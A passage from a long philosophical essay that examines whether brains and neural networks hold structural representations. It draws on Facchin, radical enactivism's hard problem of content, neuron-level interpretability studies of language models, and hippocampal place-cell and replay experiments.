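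Even such a graph might not be enough. Facchin grants that structural resemblance carries over from one step to the next, but O'Brien and Opie's definition requires only some parts to match. In a graph with four nodes, the wiring might match the first two and the world might match the last two, so the two matches would share no nodes. Researchers would need to show that the same nodes match both the wiring and the world.

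### Weights that serve many targets

Another candidate is the strengths, or weights, of connections, where many predictive processing theorists locate the brain's model. Facchin objects that these weights store things in superposition, meaning that each memory depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many memories. We therefore can't pair weights one-to-one with things in the world.

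A tiny invented network shows what he means. Its output is the distance in metres to keep from a striped object. One input is always 1 for something striped, and the other is 1 if the object moves and −1 if it lies still. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The output should be 6 for a moving object, which is probably a tiger, and 2 for a still one, which is probably a toy. Weights of 4 and 2 achieve this, because 4 + 2 = 6 and 4 − 2 = 2. Neither weight is specific to tigers, because both contribute to both answers. If the first rises to 5, for example, the distances become 7 and 3.

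Facchin argues that content would become indefinite if the theory let one part of a vehicle pair with two things. Suppose a map has a dot a* above a dot b*, where "above" stands for "north of". Dot a* pairs with Aston, but b* pairs with both Burley and Colby. Facchin counts the map as accurate if Aston is north of either town, so its content is "Aston is north of Burley or Aston is north of Colby". This brings back the disjunction problem, because the map is wrong only if Aston is north of neither. The problem also arises if "above" pairs with two relations, such as "north of" and "richer than". It doesn't arise when two dots both stand for Burley, so Facchin allows that.

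| Aston is north of | Map read with "or" | Map read with "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Burley and Colby | Accurate | Accurate |
| Burley only | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Colby only | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Neither | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

But Facchin doesn't explain why we should read the map with "or". A road sign with two names on one arrow is wrong if either town lies in another direction. The "and" reading is just as definite as the content of an ordinary map, and it leaves more room for error. How a system uses the map could decide between the two readings. A robot that drives south from Aston with parcels for both towns will fail to deliver some of them unless both towns lie to the south, which favours "and".

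A more basic reply is that each weight in the striped-object network pairs with a dependency rather than with an animal. The 4 is the average distance appropriate for striped objects, and the 2 is the amount that movement adds to that distance or stillness subtracts from it. Since a generative model is supposed to match dependencies among things, these may be the right items to pair with weights. This reading works only because the inputs these weights connect to, stripes and movement, are easy to interpret. In a large network, most weights connect to inner units, so we first need to know whether those units have definite roles.

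### What neurons in language models do

Until recently, the prevailing answer supported Facchin. Researchers who study the inner workings of artificial networks also describe superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that the field misread this evidence, and that most of the apparently arbitrary packing is growth from one use to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at the company Goodfire examined the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. They estimate that about 90% of these sides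 have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that most neurons in a related model have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, although some have several unrelated roles. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blog post by inneratom-ai (2026), reports the same measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, rising from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. So even if each neuron has only one role, a single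 prediction uses a great many of them. The bloggers have not yet tested the figure of 90%.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model makes the name "John" more likely both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel, so it contributes the same thing to two unrelated facts. Facts are spread across neurons, since the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong. Whether the pairing is one-to-one therefore depends on whether we pair neurons with whole facts or with the concepts that make them up.

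These findings concern neurons, while Facchin's premise concerns weights. Shone and Dunlap connect the two in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its activity, to the running total that later layers use. These numbers are weights that belong to that neuron alone. If the neuron makes one kind of contribution, so does its list. Facchin means his premise to cover sets of weights, and this counts against it for some of those sets. It doesn't count against the premise for single weights, because each number on the list changes only one coordinate of the total, and every other neuron in the layer can change that coordinate too. The findings also don't cover the weights that control how one token affects another.

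A neuron with one function could still be only a detector. Even many neurons with clear functions resemble the world only if the links among them match relations among the things they stand for. Tigges and colleagues trace how earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later ones use its output, which is the right place to look for such links. But they wanted to find out what each neuron does, and did not set out to test whether the links match anything outside the text.

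### Patterns of activity

The definition of resemblance requires only some parts of a system to match, so perhaps we can ignore the weights and look only at activity. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a trained network's activation space resembles the domain it has learned about, with similar things at nearby points. Facchin accepts that such resemblances exist but gives two reasons why they don't help.

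He argues first that the weights must be part of the vehicle, because learning makes a network more accurate by changing them. This doesn't follow. A surveyor can make a better map by buying a better compass, but the compass isn't part of the map. Changing the weights also changes the patterns of activity they produce, and the new arrangement of those patterns may explain why the network is more accurate.

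Facchin's second reason is that an activation space is as abstract as a graph. It contains every pattern that could occur, while the network produces only one pattern at a time. He allows that the resemblance of the whole space may give each pattern its content, but a single pattern would then be like a single reading on the tank gauge.

This is right about the space as a mathematical object, but the patterns in it are physical. Shone and Dunlap changed the model's later output by switching neurons off. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, so a pattern has much the same effect in different layers.

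The claim that a network produces one pattern at a time also fails for text-trained models. These models have a separate pattern for each token in each layer. If a sentence mentions Aston, Burley and Colby, the patterns for all three names exist together, and later layers can combine information from them. If the distances between those patterns match the distances between the towns, the model has a physical vehicle with several parts present at once. Whether later processing relies on those distances is a separate question, as it was for the two delivery robots.

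### The whole brain as the vehicle

One could instead say that the whole brain is the vehicle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston suggests that the brain's anatomy mirrors the causal structure of the world. For example, an object's identity and location can vary independently, and the visual cortex has separate pathways for them. Facchin grants the resemblance but calls the result a Pyrrhic victory, because the brain's target would be the entire world, whereas scientists want to know which brain states represent a face or a tiger. And because a brain is always in causal contact with the world, it could never be detached from its target.

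The point about detachment sets too strict a standard. A globe in a classroom is always in causal contact with the Earth, but pupils can use it to find Tokyo without anything in Tokyo guiding their fingers. Detachment depends on whether the target is driving the use of the representation at the time.

Kiefer and Hohwy's version deals with the point about faces and tigers. They treat patterns of activity as the vehicle's parts and the causal links between patterns as its relations, so a particular pattern can stand for tigers. Facchin replies that if a pattern's role within the brain fixed its content, the pattern would have that content even if the brain resembled nothing, so resemblance would be redundant. He adds that if the causal links are part of the vehicle, they can't also be inferences that the brain performs on the vehicle.

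In his later paper, Facchin suggests that defenders of predictive processing look for what he calls a structural simulation instead of a map. For example, a shop's computer is in a state that stands for 40 shirts. When someone enters a sale of 3, the computer moves to a state that stands for 37. Its changes of state match what happens on the shelves, even though nothing in the machine is laid out like the shop. These changes of state are physical events, so the objection about graphs doesn't apply, and it doesn't matter that the computer uses arbitrary symbols.

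Facchin, an anti-representationalist, notes that the process would then be the representation and not something that operates on representations. Gładziejewski would also need a different prototype, because a street map doesn't change in ways that match changes in the street. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, would do. People turn its handle to find out where the planets will be, and this works because its wheels constrain one another's motion in the proportions that hold among the orbits. To show that a brain or network contains such a simulation, an experimenter would have to change one of its states and check that the others change as the corresponding things in the world would.

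## Radical enactivism and the hard problem of content

Suppose an experimenter does this with the voles on Stoat Island. She finds inner states that affect one another the way stoats and crickets do, and she shows that voles whose states match the island better live longer. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin could accept both findings and still deny that anything in a vole's brain is accurate or inaccurate about stoats.

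Enactivists explain cognition by an organism's interaction with its surroundings. The radical version that Hutto and Myin set out in *Radicalizing enactivism* (2013) adds that basic minds have no content. In their sense, a state has content only if it has correctness conditions, meaning that it takes things to be a certain way and they might not be that way. They count animal minds as basic, along with much of what people do, such as "catching a swirling leaf".

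Hutto and Myin hold in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) that a frog snapping at a fly is directed at the fly without representing it as a fly, as food or as anything else. They call this contentless directedness "Ur-intentionality" and explain it by the frog's evolutionary history, in which responding to flies got frogs fed.

Hutto and Myin accept that people have thoughts that are true or false. In a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Thompson (2018) explains that they think content arises in two steps. First, creatures without content attend to the same things and imitate each other, which makes social learning possible. Then communities develop public symbols and practices of making claims, in which what speakers say has to match how things are, not just what others say. Unlike a vole, a child who says there is a stoat in the garden can be wrong by a standard she shares with her listeners.

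### The hard problem as an argument

Hutto and Myin's main reason for denying content to basic minds is what they call the Hard Problem of Content. In its original form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A naturalist may explain content only by things that science already recognizes.
2. For basic minds, science offers information as covariation, which means that the state of one thing varies reliably with the state of another.
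3. Covariation is not content.
4. Therefore, a naturalist has no content to give basic minds.

They add that we can explain what basic minds do without content, so we lose nothing by giving it up.

Few philosophers dispute the third premise. The crickets' silence covaries with the presence of stoats, but it doesn't represent stoats as present. If rain silences the crickets, their silence has a different cause but isn't false. In *The given and the hard problem of content*, Salis (2022) compares the argument to one by Wilfrid Sellars, who held that perceptual episodes alone can't justify knowledge.

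The second premise is more vulnerable, because theories of structural representation appeal to resemblance and use as well as covariation. Hutto and Myin therefore extend the argument to any combination of covariation, structural isomorphism and biological function. Covariations and isomorphisms are common in nature, they argue, and have no built-in standard of correctness. A biological function does bring a standard, since a frog's visual system can fail to do what natural selection preserved it for, but they deny that this is a standard of truth. Selection favoured frogs that ate more flies, regardless of whether the frogs represented the flies as flies, as food or as small dark moving things.

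Many philosophers treat the frog as a puzzle about which content its state has. Hutto and Myin conclude that the state has no content, but the example doesn't support this. If three descriptions fit equally well, the state's content could be too coarse to distinguish between them, as a street plan can show a building without showing whether it is a church or a concert hall. To rule this out, they need an argument that inner structures can't be accurate or inaccurate at all.

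### Does resemblance plus use add correctness?

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto make such an argument in *Similarity-Based Cognition*. They accept that brains may contain structures that resemble the world, and that the resemblance may explain why an animal succeeds. But they reject the further inference that defenders of structural representation make from resemblance to content. The defenders argue that because one structure can mirror another more or less accurately, it has accuracy conditions and therefore content.

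Segundo-Ortin and Hutto use the tide as a counterexample. Someone who knows how tides work can use the water level to work out changes in the Moon's position relative to the Earth. Her conclusion may be true or false, and it will be reliable only if the tides correspond to the Moon's movements. But the water doesn't represent the Moon, accurately or otherwise. They say the same of the mercury in a thermometer. In both cases, a person makes the claim, and the correspondence only helps her get it right.

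A defender can reply that the first delivery robot uses the match between its activity levels and the towns, whereas the sea doesn't use the match between the tide and the Moon. When one of the robot's levels slips, it drives to the wrong town. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto would say that the robot fails at its task because its states no longer match the roads, but that failing because of a mismatch isn't the same as representing something wrongly.

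Segundo-Ortin and Hutto say this even of systems that detect and correct their failures. The philosopher Jonny Lee had argued that if a system adjusts its behaviour in response to a mismatch between an inner structure and its task, we have reason to ascribe error to it, and therefore content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto imagine a system that, like Tonneau at his new apartment, tries one key after another until the door opens. It responds to each mismatch, but nothing in it represents the lock as having a certain shape.

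This system is much cruder than a generative model. A key's failure to turn shows only that it is the wrong key, which doesn't help the system choose the next one to try. The listener who misjudged where the barking came from could correct the estimate in the right direction and by a suitable amount. A good theory would acknowledge this difference, and an enactivist can do so by saying that the listener has a better way of bringing their states into line with the world. A sophisticated correction doesn't by itself show that there was a false representation to correct.

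The neuroscientist Eric Thomson put a harder case to Hutto and Myin in a discussion on the *Brains Blog*. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. When it starts, it babbles, and by listening to itself it gradually comes to match the adult. If it is deaf by then, it never learns the song. Thomson explains this by proposing that the bird has stored a representation of the song and compares its own attempts with it. He adds that a map of New York can be more or less accurate, and he sees no reason to describe a map in the brain differently.

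Myin replied that hearing the song changes the bird's brain in a specific way, and that this change later guides its learning. In his view, the correspondence between the brain and the song fully explains the learning, and calling it stored information adds nothing. He borrowed the phrase "specificity without specification" for this.

If one note of the stored pattern shifted during the silent months, the bird would learn to match the pattern perfectly but sing a note that the adult never sang. Thomson could say that the bird remembered the song wrongly, while Myin could say that the pattern no longer corresponds to the song, so the bird sings a different one. Both would expect the same behaviour and look for the same change in the brain. Thomson's description seems more natural, since there is a particular song that the bird was supposed to learn. But no recording of the bird's neurons could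 show that "wrongly" means more than a mismatch that matters to the bird.

### Maps without content

Some defenders have tried to avoid the problem by separating representation from content. They suggest that a brain structure that works as a map may be a representation even if nothing makes it true or false. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto answer that being like a map isn't enough, because everything is like a map in some respect, just as people are like protozoa in having cells. To work as a map, the structure would have to be used as a traveller uses one, with another part of the brain comparing the routes it shows and choosing between them.

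Radical enactivists argue that the rat brain recordings philosophers cite most often don't show that brains represent the world through structural resemblance. Activity that runs ahead of the animal might instead be an early part of its movement. They also suggest that brains may temporarily rearrange existing structures to resemble whatever the animal is dealing with, without those structures standing in for anything.

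This objection is easier to test than the one about content. If researchers found that another brain area read off the alternatives, evaluated them and selected one, the analogy with a traveller would be much stronger, and Segundo-Ortin and Hutto would have to rely on their first argument alone.

### Prediction and the first guess

In predictive processing, a brain learns by making predictions. Andy Clark's summary of his book *Surfing Uncertainty* gives the example of predicting the next word in a sentence. Knowing grammar would help, but trying to predict words is also a way to learn grammar. Clark calls this "bootstrap heaven" because the learner can acquire the knowledge it needs by attempting the task.

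Hutto (2018), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, asks how a brain could start making guesses in the first place, a problem he calls "bootstrap hell". To guess that a stoat is near, a brain must already have a state that is about stoats, and the hard problem of content is that covariation can't supply one. Hutto keeps predictive processing but reinterprets it. On his view, people make predictions with content, while brains have only "embodied expectations", which have no content.

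Korbak (2019) answers that unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, can produce representations with content, and gives neural language models as an example. These models show that a learner needs no knowledge to begin, since a network can start with random weights and still learn to predict well. This answers Hutto if he is asking how prediction could get started. It doesn't explain how the resulting states come to be true or false, because an enactivist can describe the trained network as a set of very well-tuned expectations. Korbak also argues that Hutto and Myin's own account of the origin of content needs the same kind of bootstrapping.

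In a commentary on Hutto's paper, Piekarski (2017) argues that predictions cannot be separated from expectations, because in a model with many levels, predictions at lower levels depend on the content of predictions at higher levels. But this assumes that the higher levels have content. The levels pass patterns of activity to one another, and a pattern will have the same effect on the level below whether or not it is about anything.

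Gärtner and Clowes (2017) raise a more practical complaint in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*. They doubt that Hutto's version of predictive processing explains anything better than the original, because the two have the same mechanisms and differ only in the words used to describe them. That seems right, but it also means that representationalists can't count the experimental successes of predictive processing as evidence for their side.

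### Whether the problem was already solved

Miłkowski argues in *The Hard Problem of Content* (2015) that philosophers had solved the problem decades before Hutto and Myin named it. He agrees that covariation isn't content. He thinks no ordinary relation between a state and its target could be content, because a relation exists only if both of the things it relates exist. Someone who hallucinates a tiger has a state about a tiger, but there is no tiger for the state to covary with or resemble. If content were such a relation, false content would be impossible.

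According to Miłkowski, the main theories avoid this by adding something else, and Fred Dretske's adds a function. For example, when a working fuel gauge's needle points to half, it indicates that the tank is half full. Indication can't be false, since a needle pointing to half doesn't indicate a half-full tank if the tank is empty. But a needle stuck at half above an empty tank still has the function of indicating how full the tank is. It fails to perform that function, and anyone who relies on it will be wrong about the tank. The correctness condition comes from what the needle would indicate if it were working. In an animal, natural selection or learning supplies the function, as the designer does for the gauge.

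Hutto and Myin reply that a biological function sets only a biological standard for success. A heart that stops pumping has failed to perform its function, but it isn't false. Miłkowski can answer that some states, unlike hearts, have the function of indicating *that* something is so, and a state that fails at this is wrong about something. He then has to show that evolution produces such functions. If selection preserved a state in frogs because it fired when flies were near, its function may have been to indicate that a fly was near, or only to trigger the tongue at the right moment. Hutto and Myin have to show that the second description leaves nothing unexplained, in the songbird as well as in the frog.

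Miłkowski also denies that scientists must solve the problem before mentioning content. A physicist can report measurements without first giving a theory of measurement, and a psychologist can explain behaviour in terms of representations without first explaining what representation is. This argument defends the psychologist's practice, but not the philosophical claim that the representations are real.

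His most effective objection is that radical enactivists hold language to a looser standard than brains. Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages but insisted that his definition didn't work for natural ones, and Miłkowski says that nobody has since defined truth for a whole natural language to Tarski's standards. We can say what would make a simple English sentence true, but vision scientists can also say when simple perceptual states are accurate. If we may assume, without a complete theory, that sentences have correctness conditions, Miłkowski sees no reason to refuse the same assumption for perception. The consistent alternative is to deny that anything is ever true, but any argument for that would undermine itself.

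Hutto and Myin see no inconsistency in holding that the problem is insoluble with some resources and soluble with others. They use anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology and social neuroscience to explain content, and they defend a "relaxed" naturalism that doesn't require philosophers to reduce content to something more basic. The reply is logically sound, but representationalists can adopt the same relaxed naturalism, since neuroscience is also a science and neuroscientists refer to representations all the time.

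It also commits Hutto and Myin to explaining how content arises from social practices, and so far they have given only an outline. Thompson, himself an enactivist, calls the outline "a proposal for an account" and says it doesn't explain how public symbols could develop among creatures that had no mental contents. Hutto and Myin answer that the creatures needed only to be directed at things and at each other, which Ur-intentionality allows. This answer avoids circularity, but it doesn't explain how creatures that imitated each other came to make claims. Another enactivist, Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, argues in *From Deed to Word* that Hutto and Myin make this step look too large, because practices with content are a further extension of action and don't differ from it in kind.

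The philosopher Daniel Williams (not the Williams who wrote about the frog and the asteroids) questions the demand itself. He argues that philosophers took their idea of content from sentences, which are either true or false under a precise description. Maps and models are accurate to some degree and for some purpose, and nobody expects a map to determine whether it shows flies or food. If a generative model has this looser kind of accuracy, and its structure is what keeps an animal alive, he thinks cognitive science needs nothing more. This is the best answer to the argument from the frog. It doesn't refute Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, who would call the looser accuracy a useful match, so Williams has to defend the claim that a useful match already counts as content. Colombo's *Neural Representationalism, the Hard Problem of Content, and Vitiated Verdicts* (2014) also defends neural representations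 against Hutto and Myin.

### Learning from the language that has content

A text-trained model learns from public language, where Hutto and Myin think content is found. The sentence "Burley is 10 kilometres from Aston" is true or false by a standard that its readers share, so the hard problem doesn't arise for the training data. Enactivists who have written about language models mostly ask whether the models are speakers or agents, rather than whether their inner states are about anything.

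Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023) argue in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, and that a language model can capture the statistical outline of those patterns. This would explain how it writes so well without any mental capacities. But they think the statistics of text reflect only part of meaning, because writing is only one part of how people use language. Durt, Froese and Fuchs add in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that language use is bound up with experience and understanding.

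Birhane and McGann (2024) are more critical. In *Large Models of What?*, they reject the assumption that a language is a complete thing that data could capture. They argue that language is something people do with bodies, together with others and with something at stake, and that current models lack all three features. They therefore deny that a model's output is the same phenomenon as human language. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024, revised March 2026) likewise conclude that language models aren't autonomous agents, partly because they don't generate their own goals or norms.

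None of this settles whether three points in a model's activation space could be about Aston, Burley and Colby. A structure can represent something without being an agent, as a street plan does. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's argument would apply to the points just as it applies to a brain. On their view, if the distances between the points match the distances between the towns and the model relies on the match, the match explains the model's correct answers without giving the points any content. Anyone who rejects the argument for voles has no reason to accept it for the model.

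Enactivists have long held that linguistic competence requires "sense-making", the meaningful perspective that a living being has on its world. Language models now have a kind of competence that these theories deemed impossible without it, so *Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents enactivists with a dilemma: either models can make sense of things without a living body, or this competence doesn't require sense-making. An enactivist who chooses the second option can no longer treat fluent, accurate talk as the mark of a creature that makes claims. They have to look for that mark elsewhere, perhaps in what Birhane and McGann say a speaker has at stake.

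## Recordings from the hippocampus

Defenders of structural representation can cite evidence from real brains as well as examples involving maps and imaginary animals. The hippocampus, which lies deep inside the brain, contains cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place, and scientists and philosophers often describe these cells as a map. Researchers have recorded from hundreds of them at once, followed their activity while the animal rests, and switched some of them on with light.

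### Do rats take shortcuts?

Before these recordings were made, the psychologist Edward Tolman had proposed that rats have an inner map. He rejected the view that a rat in a maze only learns which movement to make at each point. In an experiment he ran with Charles Honzik, rats learned three routes to food, and the two shorter routes shared a final stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, rats that met the block tended to switch to the longest route without trying the medium-length one, as if they knew how the routes were connected.

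Tolman's more famous test, from 1946, was whether rats would take a shortcut. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes how 56 rats learned to cross a platform and follow a winding path to food. Tolman and his colleagues then blocked the path and added 18 new ones, which fanned out from the platform. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took the path that led almost directly to where the food had been, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

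Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this result. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 experiments, including the original, with rats, monkeys and people. The subjects preferred the shortcut in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path next to the blocked one, which an animal could choose by repeating the response it had learned in training. In one study, rats whose hippocampus was damaged before training took the shortcut less often than healthy rats, but those damaged after training took it just as often. If rats worked out the shortcut from a map in the hippocampus, the later damage should also have affected their choice.

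None of this proves that rats lack a map. A rat that suddenly faces 18 new paths may be frightened or want to explore them, and then researchers can infer little from its choice about what it knows. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze is poor evidence by itself, and mention that a critic has raised similar concerns about the detour experiment. The case for a map therefore depends mainly on what researchers have found inside the brain.

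### Cells that fire together

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971 that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in a 1978 book that the hippocampus works as a cognitive map, an inner representation of places and how they relate. In 2005, Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. *The GridCAT*, a paper about software for detecting grid patterns, explains that a place cell has a single firing field, whereas a grid cell fires at many locations. These locations form a regular pattern of triangles, which could help the brain keep track of distance and direction.

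A single place cell looks like a detector, since it fires at the gate of a barn much as the frog's cell fires at a bug. Shea finds the structural resemblance in how the cells activate each other. As Williams explains, cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so they are often active together. If we pair each cell with its place, the pattern of co-activation matches the pattern of distances. The cells don't form a small picture of the barn, because cells for neighbouring places needn't be neighbours in the tissue.

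Other parts of the brain do have a map-like layout, but the brain may not use it. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin describes an experiment in which rats received infrared sensors that sent signals to the part of the cortex that handles touch. The order of the connections matched this area's layout of the body in some rats but not in others. The rats with matching connections learned faster, but both groups eventually located infrared lights equally well. Facchin concludes that the layout doesn't guide action. He accepts that co-activation among place cells is different, since changing which cells activate which others would change what the network does.

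Williams cites several models in which the hippocampus uses this pattern to find routes. In a simplified version, set in an invented barn, a rat can get from its nest to some grain by way of a beam, or by a longer route past a trough and then a gate. Each of the five places has a cell, and cells for adjacent places are linked. To plan a route, the network activates the grain cell, and activity spreads one link at a time. The beam and gate cells become active after one step, and the nest and trough cells after two. The rat then moves to the neighbouring place whose cell became active first, so it goes from the nest to the beam.

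Suppose an experimenter cuts the link between the beam cell and the grain cell but leaves the barn unchanged. Activity now reaches the trough cell after two steps and the beam cell only after four, so the rat takes the longer route. Every cell still fires in its own place. If a real rat changed its route like this, that would be strong evidence that it relies on relations among its place cells and not just on what each cell detects.

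### Sequences in resting animals

A planning network of this kind has to run while the animal is somewhere else, and place cells do become active when the animal is away from their places. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (2018) describes how Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from 50 to 100 place cells in rats as they explored a platform and then slept. Pairs of cells that had been active together during exploration tended to be active together again during sleep. Later studies found what neuroscientists call replay, in which cells that had fired in sequence along a path fired again in the same order within a fraction of a second.

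Until recently, nearly all the evidence for replay came from rodents. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* (2025) reports it in six fruit bats that alternated between flying and resting. Of the 1,386 neurons active in flight, 990 were place cells. Many neurons that were active in flight also fired while the bats rested, often in a similar order but much faster.

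When the hippocampus replays an old route, it could be just playing back a recording. The best evidence that it also produces useful new sequences comes from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. They recorded from up to 250 hippocampal neurons at once in each of four rats, in a 2-metre by 2-metre arena with 36 small wells. On each trial, a rat first had to search for chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day but changed overnight. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was always a new one, so the rat had to get home from a different starting point.

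Pfeiffer and Foster knew where in the arena each neuron fired, so they could work out which locations the neurons' activity corresponded to while the rats stood still. They found 2,028 sequences of activity that traced paths through the arena. The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered 40 centimetres to 2 metres. When a rat was away from the home well, the paths ended there more often than at any other well. They also matched the route the rat was about to take much better than the one it had just taken, including on the first 19 trials.

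These results rule out some simple explanations. Radical enactivists suggest that activity corresponding to places ahead of an animal may be an early part of its movement. But the rats weren't moving during the sequences, and they didn't tend to face the way they were about to go. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than the home well, the sequences matched that route and featured the home well less, so the neurons weren't just biased towards the home well regardless of what the rat did next.

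It is less clear that the rats used the sequences to plan. A sequence that predicts a route could cause the rat to take it, or the sequence and the route could both result from a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Pfeiffer and Foster also didn't test an arena with barriers, so a system that represented only the straight line to the home well from each place might have been as successful as one that represented how the places were connected. But the rat in the barn has to know that it can't walk straight from the nest to the grain.

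Replay may also serve other purposes. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* notes that researchers have usually taken it to consolidate memories. Some sequences appear before an animal has visited the places they correspond to. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, four rats saw food in a part of a track that they couldn't enter. While they rested afterwards, their place cells fired in the same order as when the rats later ran along that part. These sequences look like plans for a route to the food, but such plans should mostly run towards it, and the journal's reviewers pointed out that sequences in the reverse order were just as common.

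### Switching cells on and off

To find out whether animals use this activity, researchers have to interfere with it. Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues suppressed activity in the hippocampus of awake rats during sharp-wave ripples, the brief bursts of electrical activity in which replay usually occurs. According to a report on *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting*, the rats got worse at tasks that required keeping track of where they had just been, but not at tasks in which the right place stayed the same. So activity during ripples seems to matter for some kinds of navigation. But suppression removes everything that happens in a ripple, so we can't tell from this whether the relations among the cells were what mattered.

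Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, intervened much more precisely. Their mice ran along a 2-metre virtual track with their heads held still. To get sugar water, a mouse had to wait in a reward zone for 3 seconds and lick at least three times. The researchers recorded about 600 neurons in each session and identified the place cells for the reward zone and for the start of the track. They had engineered the neurons to respond to light, which let them switch on chosen cells as the mouse passed the middle of the track.

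When the researchers activated place cells for the reward zone, the mice licked more in the middle of the track, where there was no reward. On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. Activating place cells for the start of the track made the mice more likely to run past the reward zone, as if they thought they had farther to go. As a control, the researchers activated a larger number of neurons that weren't place cells, and the mice didn't lick more.

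The experiment shows that place cells help to control what a mouse does and where, but not that the mouse uses the relations among them. Stimulating the frog's bug detector would presumably make the frog snap when no bug was there, and Ramsey would still say that the detector doesn't represent anything. Cells for the reward zone are normally active when the mouse slows down and licks, and cells for the start when it runs quickly. Each group could have its own connection to the appropriate behaviour, in the same way that the delivery robot steers by a list.

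Stimulating place cells also reduced the activity of other place cells, but stimulating the control neurons did not. This result is more suggestive, because place cells seem to influence each other as members of one network. The next step would be to change how strongly particular cells influence each other, as in the barn, and check whether the mouse then chooses the wrong route.

Research on the entorhinal cortex has a similar gap. *A consistent map in the medial entorhinal cortex supports spatial memory* (2024) found that mice did better on a track when their neural activity was more consistent from one run to the next. The researchers also stimulated the region with light and concluded that spatial memory requires consistent activity. But a set of detectors would have to be consistent too, so these results don't show whether the region represents the track through structural resemblance.

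Animals may also not need the map for some journeys that seem to call for one. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals could take new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus. This fits Jadhav's result, and it may explain why Pfeiffer and Foster moved the home well every night. A map is more useful when the food moves each day, because an animal that always eats in the same spot can learn the way there from many starting points.

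### Has anyone observed a map?

Facchin doubts that more experiments of this sort would help, because he thinks place cells can't be the parts of a map. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, he argues that structural representations in a brain should be observable like any other part of its machinery, and that nobody has observed one. As with connection weights, he finds no one-to-one pairing between cells and places, because place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events. A map can have one dot for both Paris and Rome if it gets most other cities right, but Facchin says it is no longer a map if nearly every dot stands for several things.

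A possible reply, drawing on Dretske, is that a cell has the function of representing only one of the things it responds to. Facchin answers that learning could fix such a function only if learning ended, and that brains never stop reorganizing themselves. Adults, for example, can adapt to goggles that turn the visual world upside down.

A better reply pairs places with patterns of activity across many cells. Suppose one cell fires at the gate and whenever the rat smells apples, and another fires at the gate and at the trough. Neither cell is specific to the gate, but if there are no apples at the trough, they fire together only at the gate. Pfeiffer and Foster used this kind of information to work out locations from the combined activity of a hundred or more neurons. The rat's brain could do the same, but their success doesn't show that it does.

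Facchin's objection to activation spaces applies here too. A group of cells can have only one pattern of activity at a time, which is a good reason not to think of the hippocampus as a tiny street map. But in replay the order of the patterns matches the order of places along a path, so replay is more like the orrery, or what Facchin calls a structural simulation. Defending the map in this way requires evidence that each pattern causes the next because of how the places are connected. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* describes a computer model in which this happens. Its network produces new paths to a goal over familiar ground without storing individual routes, so the mechanism is at least possible.

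### Birds, colleagues and emotions

Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) tested whether people represent ideas with a code similar to the one that the hippocampus and its neighbours use to map physical space. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *how the brain makes sense with mental maps* (2016) reports that 28 people trained for several hours on a computer game in which they changed the shapes of birds. The birds differed in neck and leg length, so each shape was a point in a two-dimensional space, and certain shapes went with certain Christmas symbols. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* explains that people in the scanner watched a bird change shape for a second, imagined the change continuing for four more seconds and then picked the symbol it would lead to.

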